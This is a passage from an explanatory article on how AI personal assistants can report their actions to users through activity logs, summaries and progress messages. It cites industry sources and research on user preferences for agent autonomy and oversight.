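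Undoing an action sometimes makes things worse. If the assistant moved Novak's meeting and then moved it back, Novak would get a second notice within the hour and might wonder whether the user knows her own calendar. When a mistake is small and the other person has already accepted the change, it may be better to leave the change alone and tell the user. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat an action that notifies someone as reversible just because its software has an undo button.

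### Logs and summaries

Even a user who opens the activity log may not find what she needs, because logs tend to leave out the most useful information. According to ITPro, the records usually show that someone was entitled to give the agent a task, but they don't explain the steps it chose. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the software company Stormly, told ITPro that agents would be almost pointless if people had to confirm every intermediate step. He considers it important that the agent stays within a clear boundary and that people can reconstruct how it got from the request to the result.

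For a personal assistant, the entry "Meeting moved to Thursday 10:00" has this fault. A better one would be "Moved Sam Novak's meeting to Thursday at ten. You asked for 'Sam', and she had written this morning about Thursday." This shows the assistant's guess, so a user who meant Sam Patel can see the mistake and its cause. The software should record the name and time from the change it actually made, and the model should supply only the reason.

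An assistant can send the user a periodic summary of the log. The Indian Express reports that Josh Miller, chief executive of The Browser Company, said a personalized morning briefing is the most popular feature of the company's Dia browser. That is a company's claim about its own product, and popularity doesn't show that people catch mistakes by reading a briefing.

Urgent changes still need their own message. The assistant could start the summary with changes that other people have seen, followed by those that will soon become hard to reverse. Forty renamed files can share one line at the bottom.

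### How much do users want to hear?

Research from *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption*, by Stefano Puntoni and Thomas McKinlay, cited in The Indian Express, suggests that people are more willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. Agents with too little seemed less useful, and agents with too much made people feel they had lost freedom and control. The *Blueprint* suggests that people can keep control if they can edit, pause, stop or reverse what an agent does. These findings concern how much an agent decides, not how much it reports. Someone might happily let an assistant rearrange her whole week as long as it tells her about every change.

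Whether an assistant needs to report an action also depends on whether the user would notice the result anyway. A study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025 found that people delegated mundane tasks to its agent, such as researching and editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. A user who receives an edited document hardly needs a message saying that the assistant edited it, but a changed account setting is easy to miss, so the assistant should report it. The study recorded what early users delegated, so it doesn't show what they wanted to be told or what other people would delegate.

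During a long task, a progress message is most useful when the user can still change the outcome. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. An assistant that is searching only for non-stop flights has good reason to say so at the start, because the user may be willing to change planes to save $300. A message that it is now comparing the fourth airline is less useful, because the user has nothing to decide.

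New users may want more reports than experienced ones. The National Law Review cites surveys in which people were reluctant to let agents read their email, rebook travel, move money or shop independently, and it advises companies to explain how users can review, limit or stop an agent's actions. Since preferences vary widely, an assistant could begin by reporting every change it makes and let the user turn off the kinds of reports she finds tedious. If she turns off reports about calendar changes, the assistant should still tell her when a change fails or when Novak replies that she can't come.
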